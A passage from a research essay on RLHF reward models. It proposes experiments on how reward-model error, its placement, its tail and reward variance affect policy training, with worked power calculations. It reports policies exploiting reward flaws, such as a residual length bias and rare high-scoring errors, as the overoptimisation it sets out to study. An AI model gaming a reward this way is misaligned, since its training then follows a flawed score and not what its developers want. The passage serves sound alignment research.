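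*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) uses a frozen critic, a model that predicts whether an answer will turn out to be correct, as the reward. Over 310 steps, the critic's accuracy in ranking the policy's own answers showed no significant trend. In the steepest decline, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one fell by 0.006 per 100 steps, or less than two percentage points in total. But this result covers only the runs the paper classes as healthy. When the reward was the critic's continuous score, performance later declined as the policy exploited a remaining length bias. Neither paper used fresh human labels, and a reward model of people's preferences may well go out of date faster than a model that judges mathematics.

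### Put the same number of errors in different places

Ranking accuracy counts every mistake equally. Shang and colleagues argue that the harm depends on which responses are wrong. In their simplest setting, each response has its own adjustable number $\theta(y)$, which determines its probability, and training changes it at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(\hat r(y) - \hat J(\pi)\big)$$

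where $\hat J(\pi)$ is the policy's current average score. A response that scores below the average loses ground, so it hardly matters whether its score is slightly or badly wrong, unless it was one of the best. An error on a very rare response has little effect because the rate is proportional to $\pi(y)$. Mediocre responses are more surprising. If they are common, they attract probability early and can hold the policy back for a long time, so scoring them too low can speed up training. In a simulation with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, lowering the score of the 0.8 response to −1 sent the policy straight to the best response.

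The claim about rare responses is compatible with the earlier example of one bad response in ten thousand, which the KL-penalised optimum gave 69% of the time. The optimum describes where training ends, while the theorem from Shang and colleagues covers a limited time. For a response with a probability of 0.0001 and an error of 1, the theorem guarantees that the error shifts the policy's probabilities by at most 10 percentage points during the first 0.76 units of training time. In that time, a policy that starts with an even choice between the best and worst possible responses would reach only about 67% on the better one. The theory therefore doesn't predict when a rare error begins to matter in a full training run.

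A controlled test could use prompts with two checkable instructions, such as starting with a verb and staying under a word limit. A program can then sort the responses into top (both followed), mediocre (one) and bad (neither). One reward model scores every response correctly. Of four flawed ones, the first overrates a common type of bad response, the second overrates a rare type, the third underrates mediocre responses and the fourth underrates top ones. The errors should depend on some fixed feature of the text, because random errors largely average out. The experimenter adjusts the errors until all four flawed models misrank the same number of pairs on a test set with equal numbers of each type.

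The experiment would keep the starting model, prompts and algorithm fixed and measure the share of top responses throughout training. If the four flawed reward models produced the same curve, the location of errors wouldn't matter. Finding that underrating mediocre responses never helped, even when they started out far more common than top ones, would also count against the theory. A small benefit wouldn't count against it, because the proof guarantees a slowdown factor that grows only with the thirteenth root of the best response's rarity. For a response that appears once in a million attempts, that root is about 2.9, and constants the proof sketch doesn't specify could make the factor smaller.

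Shang and colleagues have already run part of this study. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two instructions and gave either half credit for each instruction followed or credit only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, half credit sometimes led the policy to learn only that one, while all-or-nothing credit taught it both. When the policy was about equally likely to follow either instruction at the start, both schemes tended to work. They also found cases where half credit succeeded and all-or-nothing credit failed, so the starting probabilities don't fully determine the outcome. Giving less weight to errors on improbable responses didn't consistently make accuracy a better predictor, which is less encouraging for the theory.

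### Measure the tail of the error itself

Kwa and colleagues measured the tail of the score, but their theorems depend on the reward error and its independence from the true reward. The score is much easier to measure. Their plots took about five hours on one graphics processor, and their search for high-scoring text took another eight. Measuring the error requires finding the true reward of each response and subtracting it from the score.

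One of their tools was the Hill estimator, which averages how far the top $k$ values exceed the next one on a logarithmic scale:

$$\hat\xi = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{x_{(i)}}{x_{(k+1)}}$$

The estimate is about 0.33 for the heavy tail $1/x^3$. For a light tail it should approach zero, but so slowly that an exponential tail, which is light, still gives about 0.18 from the top 1% of values. Kwa and colleagues got about 0.20 for Starling on random text, which fits either an exponential tail or a heavy one. The estimate also depends on where the reward scale's zero is set, which is arbitrary.

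A study can avoid that problem by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which errors exceed a high threshold. It would need about 86 errors above the threshold to have an 80% chance of telling a $1/x^3$ tail from an exponential one. If 1% of errors exceed the threshold, the study would need to find the true reward of about 8,600 responses.

Human ratings add their own noise. If two people rate each response separately, the experimenter can subtract each rating from the reward model's score and take the covariance of the two differences across responses. This estimates the variance of the reward error without the rating noise, as long as the raters' mistakes are independent. The tail of the error distribution is harder to estimate, because many of the largest apparent errors will come from raters misjudging responses. New raters should judge those responses again. Rating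 only high-scoring responses would save money, but it would miss an extremely harmful response with an ordinary score.

On checkable tasks the true reward is 0 or 1, so the upper tail of the error is practically the upper tail of the score. The experimenter can then concentrate on testing whether the error is independent of correctness. If it is, the scores of correct answers have the same distribution as those of wrong answers, shifted by a constant. If the errors are also normally distributed, the share of correct answers should keep rising with the score. If that share fell among the highest scores, the reassuring theorem about the KL penalty wouldn't apply to that reward model.

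This study requires no training. It varies the reward model and the source of the responses and holds the prompts and raters fixed. Training a policy on the same reward models would make the study more informative. Kwa and colleagues attribute overoptimisation to dependence between error and true reward. Their explanation would be wrong for those models if the errors looked light-tailed and independent but the true reward still fell during training.

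### Cross accuracy with reward variance

Razin and colleagues linked low reward variance to slow training, but their main comparison covered only one pass over the prompts. A less accurate reward model with higher variance could produce a better policy at that point but a worse one after longer training.

For a full test, researchers would combine three levels of accuracy with three levels of variance and train until the true reward stopped rising under every reward model. If the variances are in the ratio 64 : 8 : 1, the theory's minimum training times are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. Researchers would keep the starting model, prompts and learning rate fixed and record the true reward at every checkpoint. It would count against the prediction if the reward models' ranking never reversed, or if an accurate, low-variance reward model trained the policy as fast as the others.

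A study could lower the variance by flattening the scores only in the range where most of the starting model's responses fall, while keeping their order. Accuracy would still be perfect, but few responses would provide a useful signal. Multiplying every score by a small number probably wouldn't work. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels a constant factor. GRPO, a popular relative of PPO, usually divides by the spread of scores within each group of responses.

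A comparison with DPO would help show how reward variance affects training. Swamy and colleagues point out that reward variance can't explain their results, because they used the DPO loss, which trains the policy only on which response won and not on the scores. If the size of the scores causes the slowdown, training with DPO on rankings from the same reward models should remove it.

### Rule out other explanations

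*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* is a good example for these studies to follow because it tests several explanations for one result. The paper proves a version of the equivalence mentioned earlier, showing that training through a reward model and DPO give the same policy under ideal conditions. In practice the policies differed, so at least one of those conditions must not hold.

The researchers used the same loss, starting checkpoint and settings for both methods and changed only the training data. A second pass of ordinary DPO raised the win rate to only 52.2%, so extra training steps couldn't account for the 59.3%. Additional responses might also make the optimisation easier, even without new human judgments. If so, nearly tripling the number of prompts should have helped, but it raised one policy's win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6%.

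The remaining explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model can learn more from the same data. This leads to the risky prediction that the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. One experiment used two-word summaries, and the win rate was 21.9% with DPO and 23.2% after the extra round. Another replaced people's preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary that the model can't see, and the scores were 0.354 and 0.352.

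Both results fit the prediction, but the paper averaged only three runs per method. With so few runs, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of at least about three times the standard deviation between runs, so the paper could have missed a modest advantage. A study testing a prediction of no difference should state in advance the largest difference it will treat as negligible, then use enough runs to rule out anything larger.

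### What can stand in for the true reward?

A simulated judge is the cheapest substitute and can score every response at every checkpoint, but it may share the reward model's errors. Suppose the two have errors of the same typical size, with correlation $\rho$. The measured squared error is then $2(1-\rho)$ times the real one. It is twice the real error if the errors are uncorrelated, and 60% too low if the correlation is 0.8, so the reward model whose errors are most like the judge's looks the best. Shang and colleagues guarded against this by keeping their judge out of the set of reward models they tested. They also repeated the experiment with another judge and with a GPT model, and found similar trends.

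Independent human mistakes are less of a problem because repeated ratings average them out. More ratings don't remove preferences that labelers share but would reject on reflection, such as a liking for confident answers. Swamy and colleagues note that differences between raters often produce cyclic preferences, which rule out a single true reward.

Checkable answers have the smallest errors but cover only some tasks, and the experimenter has to choose problems of the right difficulty. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* sampled eight answers to each problem from the policy, and in 57% of cases all eight were right or all eight were wrong. The policy could not learn much from those groups with either of the rewards compared. If the policy solves a problem 90% of the time, all eight answers are right in 43% of groups. If it solves the problem half the time, fewer than 1% of groups are all right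 or all wrong.

| Stand-in | Main source of error | Check or remedy | Studies it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated judge | Errors shared with the reward model | Repeat with an unrelated judge; have people rate a sample | Coverage; variance and accuracy |
| Human raters | Noise, shared biases, cyclic preferences | Several independent ratings per response | Error on the policy's own responses; tail of the error |
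| Checkable answers | Misread answers, incomplete tests, narrow range of tasks | Inspect a sample by hand; choose problems of medium difficulty | Placement of errors; independence of error and true reward |

An experimenter can also combine a judge with people. The judge scores every response, people rate a random sample, and the experimenter uses their ratings to correct the judge's average. If the judge's scores correlate with human ratings at 0.7, this method needs about half as many human ratings to reach the same precision as human ratings alone.

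### How many reward models and runs?

Many experiments train a policy on each of several reward models, then correlate a property of the reward models with the results. Shang and colleagues used 13 reward models and four language models, averaged three runs for each combination, and found that the correlations for their accuracy measures stayed below 0.4. With 13 reward models, an observed correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to 0.78, which is compatible with both no relationship and a strong one.

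The interval comes from Fisher's transformation, $z = \operatorname{artanh}(r)$, which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. For $r = 0.4$, $z$ is 0.424, so the interval on that scale is $0.424 \pm 1.96/\sqrt{10}$. The same approximation gives the number of reward models needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4:

$$n \approx 3 + \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{0.424}\right)^2 \approx 47$$

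A study that uses Spearman correlations, as Shang and colleagues did, needs about 50 reward models. Showing that one measure predicts better than another can take more. For example, it takes about 57 reward models if the true correlations are 0.6 and 0.4 and the two measures correlate with each other at 0.8.

Reusing reward models doesn't solve the problem. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.61 in Wen and colleagues' PPO experiment would be 0.46 to 0.73 if all 90 pairings were independent, but −0.03 to 0.90 if they contained only as much information as ten independent results.

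With a fixed number of runs, adding reward models is usually better than repeating runs. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5 and half the variation between single runs is due to chance. A study with 13 reward models and three runs of each would detect the correlation about 31% of the time, compared with about 60% for a study with 39 reward models and one run of each.

Experiments that set a property directly can be smaller, because they compare groups of runs and don't rely on the differences among existing reward models. Hamidieh and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of how much the gain in reward varies by chance. When they repeated GRPO training with a different random seed, using rewards computed by a program, the gain typically differed by 12%. That implies a standard deviation of about 13% of the gain. Detecting a loss of a quarter of the gain would then take about 6 runs per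 group, and detecting a loss of a tenth would take about 26. The table assumes 6 runs per group.

| Study | Groups | Training runs | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 4 mixtures and a control, each with 2 penalties | 60 | None with a simulated judge |
| Error on the policy's own responses | 5 saved versions of one policy | 1 | 13,300 |
| Placement of errors | 1 exact and 4 flawed reward models | 30 | None |
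| Tail of the error | No training | 0 | 17,200, or none on checkable tasks |
| Variance and accuracy | 3 levels of each | 54 | None with a simulated judge |

A single run can show whether the error grew in that run, but supporting a claim about training in general would require several runs, each with its own labels.

### Saving runs and labels

Best-of-n makes large correlational studies practical because an experimenter can generate one pool of responses and use 50 reward models to select from it, without training any policies. This would suit the coverage study, but the studies of error placement and variance would still require training because they test theories about how a policy's probabilities change during training.

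Collecting more responses to each prompt can also help. Wen and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of test responses, more responses per prompt were generally better than more prompts. They then measured annotation effort as the number of comparisons needed to sort the responses, using a simulated annotator that made mistakes. When only a few comparisons were allowed, the benefit soon faded for best-of-n, and PPO showed no significant benefit.

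PoEM, a method from Hamidieh and colleagues for combining trained policies, might save training runs. For each response, it divides the probability under each policy by the probability under the shared starting model and takes the logarithm. It then finds the weighted sum of these log-ratios that best predicts a new reward and combines the policies with the same weights.

The paper's "coverage" score is the share of the variation in the new reward, on held-out responses, that the weighted sum explains. It involves no preference data. Because it measures something different from the coverage in the theorems, it can't replace the coverage coefficient in the first study. The log-ratios can be reused, however, since averaging the probability ratios over a policy's own responses gives its coverage coefficient relative to the starting model.

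The score could also help an experimenter decide which training runs to skip. Hamidieh and colleagues counted a prediction as a failure if it recovered less than half of the reward gain and was no closer to the trained policy than the starting model was. Among predictions with high coverage, 3 of 23 failed, compared with 15 of 27 among the rest. An experimenter could also calculate the score for a reward error instead of a reward. A high value would mean that earlier training had already moved policies in the direction of the error, which might make the error easier to exploit. This use is untested.

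Most of the PoEM experiments used a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. The responses used to fit the weights may also not include rare exploits. PoEM could therefore help choose which reward models to include in the coverage or variance studies, but a study of rare errors would still require training the policies.
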